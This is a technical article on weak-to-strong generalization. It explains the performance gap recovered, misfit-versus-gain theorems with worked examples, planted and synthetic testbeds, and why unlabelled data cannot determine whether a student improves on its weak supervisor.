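# Testing weak-to-strong assumptions in experiments with planted ground truth

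## Weak-to-strong training and what planting the truth makes measurable

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in machine learning when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's predictions and becomes more accurate than that model. The less capable model is the weak supervisor (much of the literature calls it the teacher), its predictions are the weak labels, and the model that learns from them is the strong student. The student's improvement over the supervisor needs explaining because training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including their mistakes. Theorists have offered several explanations since 2024, and each depends on assumptions about the data, the supervisor's mistakes or the student. Most of these assumptions are very hard to check on an ordinary dataset.

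Some researchers therefore choose the correct labelling rule themselves, called the planted concept, and build the experiment around it. They can then compute every label and every mistake instead of estimating them. In such a planted testbed, they can check whether a theory's assumption holds, and they can break it on purpose to see what happens to the student.

### The three-step experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were motivated by the problem of supervising future AI systems. Developers steer today's language models partly by having people rate the models' outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody could reliably do that for, say, a million lines of intricate code from a system more able than any programmer, so people would be the weak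 supervisors. Since there was no superhuman model to experiment on, Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Both models were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large body of general text before being trained on the task.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune (that is, train further) the small model on true labels for some task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. This gives the weak supervisor. Then have it label a second set of examples that it did not train on.
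2. Fine-tune the large model on that second set, with the weak labels and nothing else. This gives the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on the same examples and score them against true labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, splits its data into four portions: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for the test. The third portion deliberately has weak labels, because choosing the stopping point with true labels would give the student information that its supervisor never had. Burns and colleagues call that variant "cheating".

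To put a number on the outcome they define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. Training on true labels improves on the supervisor by 20 points and training on weak labels by 10, so the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

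Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A supervisor at 79%, a student at 79.5% and a ceiling of 80% also give a PGR of 0.5, though the student has improved by only half a point. When the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, PGR means very little. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because all three models scored almost perfectly on them.

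### Gain, misfit and what the student can represent

Theorists mostly use a simpler quantity, the gain, which is the supervisor's true error minus the student's true error. It requires no ceiling model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it as a difference of average squared errors, both measured against the true function on fresh inputs. If error is instead the share of wrong answers, the gain in the example above is 10 percentage points.

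Misfit is the error that remains between the student's answers and the weak labels after training. The term comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Measuring misfit doesn't require true labels.

A toy case with ten yes-or-no examples and the same accuracies as before shows how the two differ. The supervisor is wrong on examples 1 to 4. The student gets 1 and 2 right, repeats the supervisor's mistakes on 3 and 4, and makes a new mistake on 5. The student makes three errors to the supervisor's four, a gain of 10 points. They disagree on examples 1, 2 and 5, so the misfit is 30%.

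With the misfit still at 30%, the student's accuracy depends on where its three disagreements with the supervisor fall. It is 90% if all three fall where the supervisor was wrong, and 30% if all three fall where the supervisor was right. The weak labels and the student's answers alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Charikar and colleagues prove that, for squared error and under conditions on the student, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The toy case gives a sense of how much those conditions have to rule out. Without some conditions, even unlimited unlabelled examples can leave it open whether the gain is positive or negative, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

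The conditions concern what the student can express. A model's representation is the set of features it computes from an input, in practice a long list of numbers. A simple final function, often a weighted sum, turns the representation into an output. Charikar and colleagues compare the strong model to a person who speaks several languages, including Spanish and French, and starts learning Italian. The useful features are mostly there already, and the learner has to find the right combination. In many experiments, including theirs, the representation stays frozen and training adjusts only the final function. The student's reachable functions are then those that some setting of the final weights can produce.

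Realizability is the assumption that the student can represent the true concept exactly. It fails if, for instance, the right answer depends on whether a sentence is sarcastic and no combination of the student's features tracks sarcasm. Realizability doesn't guarantee that the student will learn the true concept, because the student is trained on the supervisor's answers.

### Why a theory needs assumptions

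Burns and colleagues observe that, with unlimited weakly labelled data, a student that just fits its labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. EleutherAI similarly notes that a student can outperform its supervisor only if it is somewhat bad at matching the supervisor's labels, which is what its training rewards.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a simple example in which film reviews are sorted into favourable and unfavourable. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review favourable if it contains "incredible" and unfavourable if it contains "horrible", and gives all other reviews no label. The student is a bag-of-words model, which assigns every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, ignoring their order. It can match every weak label by giving "incredible"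 a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. It then repeats the rule's mistakes, such as classifying a review containing "an incredible waste of an evening" as favourable, and it has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. This student has zero misfit and minimizes its training error perfectly, but it gains nothing over the supervisor.

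In much of the older work on noisy labels, mistakes average out. If a careless annotator flips one label in ten at random, a large dataset still shows the right pattern, because the flips follow no pattern. Lang and colleagues point out that a supervisor model (or a rule) makes systematic mistakes. Its label is a fixed function of the input, so the same kind of review gets the same wrong label every time, and more data only make the mistake easier to learn.

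Explaining weak-to-strong generalization therefore requires identifying what makes the supervisor's mistakes harder for the student to learn than the truth. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the data favour the supervisor's shortcuts, but the student starts with a higher prior on the true concept. This account is helpful, but it doesn't explain where the prior comes from, and the theories disagree about that.

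In Charikar and colleagues' analysis, the set of functions the student can reach keeps it from copying all of the supervisor's errors. The set contains the truth, leaves out some of the supervisor's error, and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reachable functions is also reachable. Lang and colleagues focus on the data instead. They assume expansion, roughly that wrongly labelled points have many correctly labelled neighbours, and robustness, meaning that the student mostly gives neighbouring points the same label. Such a student cannot reproduce a mistake without also mislabelling many nearby points that the supervisor labelled correctly.

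*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the student can use, from hard ones, which only the student can use. It assumes overlap, meaning that enough examples contain both. The supervisor labels those examples correctly by the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on prior knowledge from pretraining, which must leave the student close enough to the true concept before it is trained on weak labels.

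Zeinalpour and Najafi survey another group of explanations, which depend on the training recipe, such as stopping early or penalizing large weights more heavily in the student than in the supervisor. The experimenter chose the recipe, so it is easy to check whether it was followed. The other assumptions are about facts the experimenter usually does not know.

| Assumption | In plain words | What one must know to check it |
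|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Some final function on the student's features equals the true concept | The true label of every point, and the student's reachable functions |
| Convex student class | Any weighted average of two reachable functions is also reachable | The student's reachable functions |
| Expansion | Large enough sets of wrongly labelled points have many correctly labelled neighbours | The supervisor's error at every point, which points are neighbours, and the student's reachable functions |
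| Robustness | The student gives most points the same label as most of their neighbours | The function the student has learned, and which points are neighbours |
| Overlap | Enough examples contain both an easy and a hard pattern | Which patterns each point contains, and the supervisor's error with and without the easy one |
| Prior knowledge from pretraining | The student starts out close to the true concept | The true concept itself, and the student's features before fine-tuning |

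Researchers can test only two of the six assumptions, convexity and robustness, without knowing the ground truth. Convexity is the easiest of the six to test. It holds automatically when training adjusts only a final weighted sum, but there is generally no reason to expect it when training changes a whole neural network.

Expansion is much harder to check. A finite sample of reviews may contain no close paraphrases even if the full population contains many, so Lang and colleagues need a separate procedure that produces a neighbour for any given point. Testing every possible set of points is also computationally infeasible, so they consider only the sets of mistakes that the student's reachable functions could produce, and even then they use a randomized approximation.

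Overlap is hard to measure for a different reason. The supervisor and student can both answer correctly whether an example contains only the easy pattern or both the easy and hard patterns, so their accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of example. Shin and colleagues call the overlapping examples latent, and on real data they have to estimate which examples overlap.

A good test set with true labels is enough to estimate PGR and the gain, because both are averages and a sample estimates an average well. But a few thousand labelled reviews cannot show whether realizability or expansion holds, because realizability is a claim about every input and expansion is a claim about whole families of sets.

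### What an experimenter can fix

A planted testbed can fix the true concept, the supervisor's errors and the student's representation.

When a concept is planted, the true label comes from a formula or program that the experimenter wrote. The experimenter can therefore generate as many new inputs as needed and label them exactly. With human labels, a student that corrects an annotator's mistake is marked wrong. Planting the concept also makes it possible to measure how close something is to the truth. In Yao and colleagues' model, for example, the concept depends on a single direction in the input space, and prior knowledge is the alignment between that direction and the one that dominates the pretraining data.

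An experimenter can control the supervisor's errors in two ways. One is to handicap the supervisor and let the errors follow, as Shin and colleagues do in their simulations by setting the hard features to zero in the supervisor's input. The other is to write the errors in directly, with a rule that mislabels chosen examples. The second way allows a comparison between mistakes that are easy to imitate and mistakes that are not, which Burns and colleagues began with artificial supervisors. The comparison matters because the mistakes of small language models may differ in kind from those that people would make.

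By fixing the student's representation, the experimenter decides whether realizability holds. It holds by construction if the student gets exactly the features that the concept uses. Adding a known amount of noise to those features makes it fail to a degree that the experimenter can compute. Nobody has this control over a commercial language model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their strong models' training text already contained human-level performance, so the models may have had convenient features for the tasks studied that a future system would lack for tasks beyond human ability.

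In a synthetic testbed, the experimenter constructs the inputs, concept, supervisor and student. Charikar and colleagues built one in which each input is eight random numbers, which a neural network with random weights turns into sixteen features. The ground truth is a random weighted sum of these features. The supervisor has only the features learned by a much shallower network. In one version the student receives the true features, and in others it learns its own or gets a noisy copy of the true ones.

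A semi-synthetic testbed combines one planted element with natural inputs or a pretrained model. Lang and colleagues built one from their two-word rule, using real film reviews from IMDb and a student that fits a linear function to the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts text into lists of numbers. The planted element is the supervisor, which labels reviews by the rule, so anyone can work out which label it gives a review and why. Whether that label is correct still depends on the dataset's own labels, and nobody can write down the true concept of a favourable review to check whether SentenceBERT's features can express it.

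## Regression with a planted representation

Charikar and colleagues proved that a student gains at least its misfit when the task is regression, meaning that the answer to each input is a number rather than a class. The proof is short and uses each assumption once, so it is fairly easy to work out what should happen when an experimenter breaks one of them. Some of the published tests were almost certain to confirm the result.

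### The misfit theorem

Let T be the true function, W the supervisor's function, and S the function the student learns. The distance d between two functions is their squared difference, averaged over all inputs. The supervisor's error is d(W, T), the student's error is d(S, T), and the misfit is d(S, W). Besides realizability and convexity, the theorem assumes exact minimization, which means that S is the closest to W of all the functions the student can reach, measured over the whole distribution of inputs rather than a sample.

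Under these assumptions,

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

or in words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. There is no assumption about the supervisor, which can be any function at all.

It helps to picture functions as points. The reachable functions form a region without dents, the truth lies inside it, and the supervisor usually lies outside. Training moves from the supervisor to the nearest point of the region, which mathematicians call a projection. At that nearest point, the line back to the supervisor and the line on to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality, because the squared side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the other two squares. In algebra:

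1. Write W − T as (W − S) + (S − T), then square and average. This gives d(W, T) = d(S, W) + d(S, T) + 2 × average of (W − S)(S − T). The theorem follows if the last average, the cross term, is not negative.
2. Take a small step from the student towards the truth, to the function S + t(T − S), where t is a small positive fraction. S and T are both reachable, so by convexity this function is too.
3. No reachable function is closer to W than S is, so the step cannot have reduced the distance to W. Expanding the new distance gives 2t × average of (W − S)(S − T) + t² × d(S, T) ≥ 0.
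4. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. The second term vanishes, and what remains is that the cross term is not negative.

The step in line 2 needs realizability for its end point and convexity to stay inside the region. Line 3 follows from exact minimization. Charikar and colleagues remark that under realizability any misfit is "in the correct direction". In the previous section's ten-example toy case, however, a disagreement with the supervisor could just as well be a new mistake.

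### A worked example

The three functions u, z and v are orthonormal, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two has an average of 0. The average squared difference between two weighted sums of them is therefore the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

Suppose the truth is u and the supervisor has learned u + 0.5z + v, so its error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The student can represent any weighted sum of u and z but cannot represent v, so it learns u + 0.5z. The misfit between student and supervisor is 1, and the student's error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit (1.25 − 1).

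The student keeps the supervisor's error that it can express, but it cannot reproduce the error that depends on v. Its entire gain comes from this limitation. If it could also use v, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and gain nothing, and the theorem would still hold, with a misfit of zero. The table shows this case and three others, each with one change to the original example.

| What changes | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
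|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | u + 0.5z | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The student can also use v | u + 0.5z + v | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| The student's weight on z cannot exceed 0.3 | u + 0.3z | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| The student can reach only u and u + 0.9z | u + 0.9z | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| The truth is u + 0.25v | u + 0.5z | 0.8125 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

All three assumptions hold in the first three rows, and the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Convexity fails in the fourth row. The student can still reach the truth, but its only other option is slightly closer to the supervisor, and no functions in between are available. Realizability fails in the fifth row because the truth now contains a little of v. In both rows, the gain is smaller than the misfit.

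In the first two rows the gain equals the misfit exactly because the student can reach every weighted sum of its features. It can therefore move away from the truth as well as towards it, so t in the proof can be negative too. Dividing by a negative t reverses the inequality, so the cross term must be both at least zero and at most zero. It is therefore zero, and the theorem's "at least" becomes "exactly". Li and Cai list this identity among the standard results they build on. In the third row the gain can exceed the misfit because the cap on z gives the region an edge, and the student ends up on it.

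### When the truth is out of reach

Charikar and colleagues' second theorem drops the assumptions of realizability and exact minimization. Let ε be the distance from the truth to the closest function the student can reach, and let n be the number of weakly labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the same inequality holds with three extra terms added to the student's side: one of order √ε, one of order (C/n)^(1/4), where C measures how complex the student's class is, and one of order (log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4). All the functions involved must have bounded outputs. Halving either of the last two terms takes sixteen times as many examples. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in front of these terms, so a plot with points somewhat below the predicted line wouldn't contradict it.

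For a student that fits an unrestricted weighted sum, one can do the accounting exactly. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student inherits the first part in full. It sheds the second part, whose average square I'll call D here for short, but it also misses ε of the truth. So

gain = D − ε

The misfit is the average square of the part of the weak labels that the student can't express. This part includes the supervisor's inexpressible errors and the inexpressible part of the truth. If these two are unrelated, the misfit is D + ε. The gain is therefore close to the misfit when D is much larger than ε, and close to the negative of the misfit when ε is much larger than D.

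In the last row of the table, D is 0.75² = 0.5625 and ε is 0.25² = 0.0625, for a gain of 0.5. The misfit is 1, not 0.625, because both parts lie along v and add before squaring. Moving the truth only 0.0625 out of reach has halved the gain, which shows why the theorem needs √ε and not just ε. The weak labels and the student's answers are the same as in the first row, so nobody could notice the loss without knowing the truth.

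### What the testbed did

In the testbed that Charikar and colleagues built, the experimenter can set ε to zero, or at least influence it. A random five-layer network computes the sixteen true features, and its inputs come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500, to spread the data out. Each random weighted sum of the features is a new task, so the experimenter can generate any number of tasks that share one representation.

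The main version has four steps:

1. Pretrain a two-layer network for the supervisor and an eight-layer network for the student on ten tasks, with 2,000 correctly labelled examples of each. The final weighted sums of these tasks are given, and training adjusts only the representations. Then freeze both.
2. Draw 100 new tasks. For each, fit the supervisor's final weighted sum to 2,000 true labels.
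3. Have the supervisor label 2,000 fresh inputs, and fit the student's final weighted sum to those labels.
4. Measure the gain and the misfit on another 2,000 inputs, and plot one against the other, with one point per task.

In the realizable version, the student receives the true features instead. The version with noisy copies skips pretraining and adds noise to every weight of the true network, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student.

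In all three plots the points lie close to the diagonal, and Charikar and colleagues conclude that the gain is "more or less exactly the misfit". They also report further runs:

- They swapped the roles, so that the better representation belonged to the supervisor. The plots came out as mirror images, with a loss about as large as the misfit.
- They restored the original roles but cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. Fine-tuning still used 2,000 examples. The plot again resembled the swapped one, because the eight-layer network had learned a worse representation than the two-layer network.
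- They passed the final weighted sum through a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid), which makes the student's class non-convex. The gain still followed the misfit.

### Which of these runs could have failed

In the realizable run, the student's gain equals its misfit for any supervisor, because the student fits an unrestricted weighted sum of the true features. A point can leave the diagonal only if the optimizer stops short of the minimum or the sample is unrepresentative. With 2,000 examples for sixteen weights, sampling adds an error of only about 16/2,000, or 0.8%, of the misfit, by the usual rule of thumb in regression. A perfect plot is therefore a useful check that the code works and the optimizer converged, but it isn't evidence for the theorem, which already has a proof, or for its assumptions, which the experimenter built in.

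The swapped run has a similar problem. Because the supervisor is nearly perfect, its labels are nearly the true labels, and the student's misfit is nearly equal to its true error. The supervisor's error is close to zero, so it follows from the definitions alone that the gain is close to minus the misfit. The run does establish that the supervisor was nearly perfect, i.e. that the eight-layer network had learned the representation well.

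Non-realizable runs are more informative because the theorem allows a shortfall without giving its size, and the experiment measures it. However, a rough estimate suggests that the noise levels largely determined the outcome of the run with noisy copies. Small noise in the weights shifts the features roughly in proportion, so squared errors grow with the square of the noise. The supervisor's noise is five times the student's, which makes D about 25 times ε. If the two errors are unrelated, the gain should be about 24/26 of the misfit, or 92%, which is hard to distinguish from 100% on a scatter plot.

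With pretrained representations, nobody fixed the ratio of D to ε in advance. The points near the diagonal show that the student wasn't missing a large part of the truth, at least compared with its supervisor. That wasn't guaranteed, since ten weighted sums don't determine sixteen features, and a new task will therefore usually depend on something that pretraining never tested.

The data-poor run is probably the most useful because it reversed the result. The eight-layer network still learned from the two-layer one, but with 1,250 pretraining examples instead of 20,000, the gain became a loss, and the bigger network was the worse one to train on weak labels. Charikar and colleagues infer that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation, not its size or expressive power.

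The experiments tested the finite-sample terms much less stringently. Every run used finite samples, so the results do show that the slow fourth-root terms are far too pessimistic in this setting. But 2,000 examples is a lot for fitting sixteen weights, and the data-poor run reduced only the pretraining examples. A run with twenty or thirty weak labels would have been a harder test. The setup also doesn't quite meet the second theorem's assumptions, because weighted sums of features of normally distributed inputs are unbounded.

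The theorem doesn't cover the non-convex runs, and the fourth row of the table shows that the inequality can fail without convexity. The inequality still held with three different functions, which is evidence that convexity is sufficient but not always necessary. However, all three functions are increasing and act only on the final output. The student's representation stayed frozen, so the non-convexity in these runs is very different from the kind that arises when training changes a whole network.

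As evidence about how ε compares with D, each of these plots is closer to one observation than to a hundred, because its 100 points share one true network, one supervisor representation and one student representation. The points differ only in the final weighted sum and the examples drawn for it. Charikar and colleagues also used the same random seed in all their synthetic experiments.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

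Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where a model outputs probabilities and training minimizes cross-entropy. If the true probability of "yes" is p and the model's is q, the cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends both the theorem and the testbed to this setting.

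Squared error belongs to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a strictly convex curve, and the divergence between x and y is the height of the curve at x above its tangent at y. The curve x² gives (x − y)². Negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that depends on the truth and not on the model. The Pythagorean inequality used above holds for projections under any Bregman divergence, so the rest of the proof still holds. With realizability, convexity and exact minimization, the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL divergence between the two models.

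The first of two complications is that KL divergence is not symmetric. From 0.5 to 0.9 it is about 0.51, but from 0.9 to 0.5 it is about 0.37. The proof requires the student to minimize KL(student ‖ supervisor), whereas ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(supervisor ‖ student), so the theorem is about an unusual training objective.

The second complication is that the usual final functions for classification don't form a convex set. They are logistic regressions, which map a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the average of two logistic regressions generally isn't a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student learn a weighted average of k logistic regressions on the same frozen features. If the predicted probabilities are bounded away from zero, they prove the inequality with an extra error term of order √(c/k), where c is the number of classes.

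Mulgund and Pabbaraju's planted runs keep the earlier setup, with a random true network from eight inputs to sixteen features, a two-layer supervisor, an eight-layer student, ten pretraining tasks and 100 new tasks. The inputs have a standard deviation of 100, the student averages k = 100 logistic regressions, and the tasks have c = 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. They find that gain and misfit are nearly equal throughout, though the points scatter more at 100 classes. The wider scatter is consistent with the error term √(c/k), which rises from 0.14 with two classes to 1 with 100. This comparison is only rough, because the theorem also leaves the constant in front of this term unspecified.

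These runs could have failed in more ways than the realizable regression run. The student's representation was pretrained, not planted, so nothing ensured realizability, which this version of the theorem still requires. The training objective isn't convex in the student's weights, so the optimizer could have got stuck. The gain can also exceed the misfit at the edges of a class of averages. The near-equality of gain and misfit was therefore an empirical finding rather than a mathematical identity. But it concerns cross-entropy, which a student can lower by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without getting more answers right. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement in accuracy.

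On text and image datasets, the misfit was larger than the gain. When they rescored both models against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the true labels, the points moved back towards the line. This is a sensible diagnosis, because it suggests that a failure of realizability caused much of the discrepancy. But it can't separately confirm the inequality, because the rescoring replaces the truth with a function that the student can reach, which makes it another check that can't fail.

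### Comparing whole output distributions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) also use regression in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but they measure distance differently. (This paper is separate from the 2026 one on pretraining.) They normalize each model's positive outputs to sum to 1 over all inputs, then compare two models by the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. The result depends on how each model's output is spread across inputs and does not depend on its overall level.

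Under the same assumptions as before, they prove the misfit inequality for a student that minimizes reverse KL, their term for the divergence with the student's distribution as the first argument. For forward KL, which puts the supervisor's distribution first as in ordinary training, they also need a certain weighted divergence between the truth and the student to be at most zero. This condition depends on the true function, so checking it would require a planted truth.

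Their testbed has a deeper, sixteen-layer true network and again uses a two-layer supervisor, an eight-layer student and 100 new tasks with 2,000 examples. Each direction of the divergence has three versions: the student has the true features, both models are pretrained, or both have noisy copies of the true network. The student's noise is 0.1. The main text gives 20 pretraining tasks and a supervisor noise of 3, but an appendix gives 10 tasks and a noise of 9, which may be a variance, since 3² = 9.

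In all six plots the points cluster around the diagonal. The reverse-KL plot with the true features deserves the least weight, because if the student's best function isn't at the edge of its class, the two-sided step in the proof works for KL divergence too, and the inequality becomes an equality. The noisy copies are also an easy case. Noise of 3 is many times larger than the weights of a network this size under common initializations, so the supervisor's features were probably close to random, and almost any student would have had the better representation. The forward-KL plots are more interesting, since the experimenters built nothing into the testbed to make the additional condition true. But a plot of gain against misfit doesn't show whether the condition held in those runs or whether the inequality can hold without it.

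### Bounds without realizability or convexity

Theorists have also looked for inequalities that need neither assumption. Yao and colleagues prove that, in classification, the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. This bound applies very widely, but it limits only the size of the difference, so the student may do better or worse than the supervisor. The constant is also large, about 650 if the smallest probability that any of the models outputs is 0.01.

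Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, recover the direction by averaging over many possible supervisors, since a different training sample would have produced a different supervisor and therefore a different student. Their inequality has the familiar form: the student's error is at most the supervisor's error, minus the misfit, plus a residual. However, every term is an average over training runs. For squared error, the residual is twice the product of two root-mean-square distances: the student's distance from the truth, and its distance from the average of the supervisors that could have led to that same student. If the student matches this average supervisor, the residual is zero and the gain is at least the misfit.

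The strength of this bound depends largely on the averaging. With one fixed supervisor, the average supervisor is just that supervisor, and the second distance is the square root of the misfit. In the worked example, the residual is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.25 − 1 + 1 = 1.25 on the student's error. This equals the supervisor's own error, while the student's actual error is 0.25.

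Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average supervisor generally cannot be computed in practice. But for an example in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), they prove that as the student grows, the residual shrinks to zero while the misfit stays above zero. That example also satisfies the old convexity assumption, but the earlier misfit theorems give no reason why a larger student should help.

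## Why unlabelled data cannot replace the planted truth

Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gain based on the misfit, which anyone can measure, provided that the student can represent the true concept. Whether it can depends on what the true concept is. Li and Cai work out how much can be learned from unlabelled data alone, and even the sign of the gain may remain undetermined. In statistical terms, the gain is not identified, because two different values of it are consistent with exactly the same observations.

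### What the student keeps and what it sheds

As in the previous section, a student that fits an unrestricted weighted sum of frozen features improves on its supervisor by D − ε, where D is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express and ε is the part of the truth that it can't express. The supervisor's error is D plus the part the student can express, and the student's error is that same expressible part plus ε. These sums are exact for squared error because whatever the student can't express is uncorrelated with everything it can, so the squares add without a cross term.

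The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good its student will be. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisor's error is 5, made up of parts of size 4 and 1, and ε is 2. If the student drops the larger part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it drops the smaller part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

### Two worlds with the same observations

Li and Cai's central example has eight equally likely inputs. Each input consists of three independent signs, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can represent weighted sums of u and z but cannot represent v. The supervisor is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in the first world and −(u/2 + v) in the second.

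| u, z, v | Supervisor | Student | Truth, world 1 | Truth, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| +, +, − | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| +, −, + | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| +, −, − | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, +, + | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −, +, − | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| −, −, + | −2 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −, −, − | −4 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Supervisor's error** | | | 3.25 | 11.25 |
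| **Student's error** | | | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| **Gain** | | | −1 | 3 |

Someone without true labels sees only the first three columns, which are the same in both worlds. In the first world, the supervisor is right about v, so the student drops something true and D is 0. In the second, the supervisor has the wrong sign on v, so the student drops that mistake and D is 4. ε is 1 in both worlds.

Training more students on the same weak labels or using a cleverer statistic doesn't help, because any procedure that uses only the visible columns gives the same answer in both worlds, or the same mix of answers if it is randomized. The answer "the student is better" is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the procedure's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. The example doesn't depend on a poor student either, since this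 student would have an error of 1 in both worlds if trained on true labels, well below the supervisor's.

The information that is missing turns out to be quite small. With T for the truth, W for the supervisor and S for the student, as before, at every input

(W − T)² − (S − T)² = W² − S² − 2T(W − S)

The averages of W² and S² are visible, and for this kind of student their difference is the misfit. So

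gain = misfit − 2 × average of T(W − S)

The only unknown is the average that measures how strongly the truth is correlated with what the student discarded. Here the student discarded v, the misfit is 1, and the average of Tv is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second. Subtracting twice this average from the misfit gives 1 − 2 = −1 in the first world and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

If realizability holds, this average is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If it fails, the average is at most √(ε × misfit) in size, so the gain is at least misfit − 2√(ε × misfit), which is positive when ε is less than a quarter of the misfit. In the previous section's example with the truth at u + 0.25v, the misfit was 1 and ε was 0.0625, so the bound is 0.5. This is exactly the gain in that example, so the truth had moved in the worst possible direction. Li and Cai prove that no tighter interval is possible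 without further information. However, the unlabelled data don't provide a limit on ε, so it has to come from another source.

Choosing between supervisors is a separate problem. Suppose a second supervisor is −2u + z − v, and the student can train on a weighted average of the two sets of labels. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first world, and the reverse in the second. The best weights also swap when the truth is realizable. For example, if the truth is u/2 in one world and −u/2 in the other, the student can represent it and gains 1 from either supervisor in both worlds, but the best weights still differ between the worlds in the same way.

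### Agreement between supervisors

Some established methods can estimate accuracy without true labels. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021), for instance, uses a "triplet method" to estimate the accuracy of several label sources from unlabelled data. Here, yes-or-no labels are coded as +1 and −1, and a source's accuracy is the average product of its label and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin toss. If three sources make their mistakes independently, the average product of any two sources' labels equals the product of their accuracies. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the three pairwise averages are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The first accuracy is then √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, provided the sources are better than chance.

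The method depends on the assumption that the sources make independent mistakes. If three sources all make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly, and the method gives each an accuracy of 1. Checking whether they share mistakes requires the true labels, so the method has to assume the information that the unlabelled data lack. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a similar result for classifiers applied to a new kind of data. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be identified only if the other assumptions already determine the true labels.

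Li and Cai work out which version of the assumption would help to choose weights for a student. Each supervisor's error must be uncorrelated with the students trained on the *other* supervisors, which doesn't follow from the supervisors' errors being uncorrelated with one another. Under this condition, with at least three supervisors and barring some degenerate cases, the best weights depend on only one unknown number, but the gains remain unidentified.

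### When the supervisor's training rule is known

Supervisors usually learned from true labels, so their predictions carry some information about the truth. If each supervisor were exactly the least-squares fit to the truth on features the experimenter knows, that would rule out both worlds in the table. A least-squares fit can't have a larger average square than the function it was fitted to, and the supervisor's average square is 6 while the truth's is 1.25.

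What remains unknown is the part of the truth that is uncorrelated with all of the supervisors' features. Call this the hidden part, and define the hidden part of any other function in the same way. Li and Cai define a supervisor's leakage, ℓ, as the hidden part of the student trained on its labels. Their leakage law states that

all gains are identified ⇔ ℓ = 0 for every supervisor

In the formula for the gain, the hidden part of T matters only through its correlation with W − S. W is built from the supervisor's own features, so it has no hidden part, and only the hidden part of S can matter. For choosing the best weights, it is enough that all the leakages are equal.

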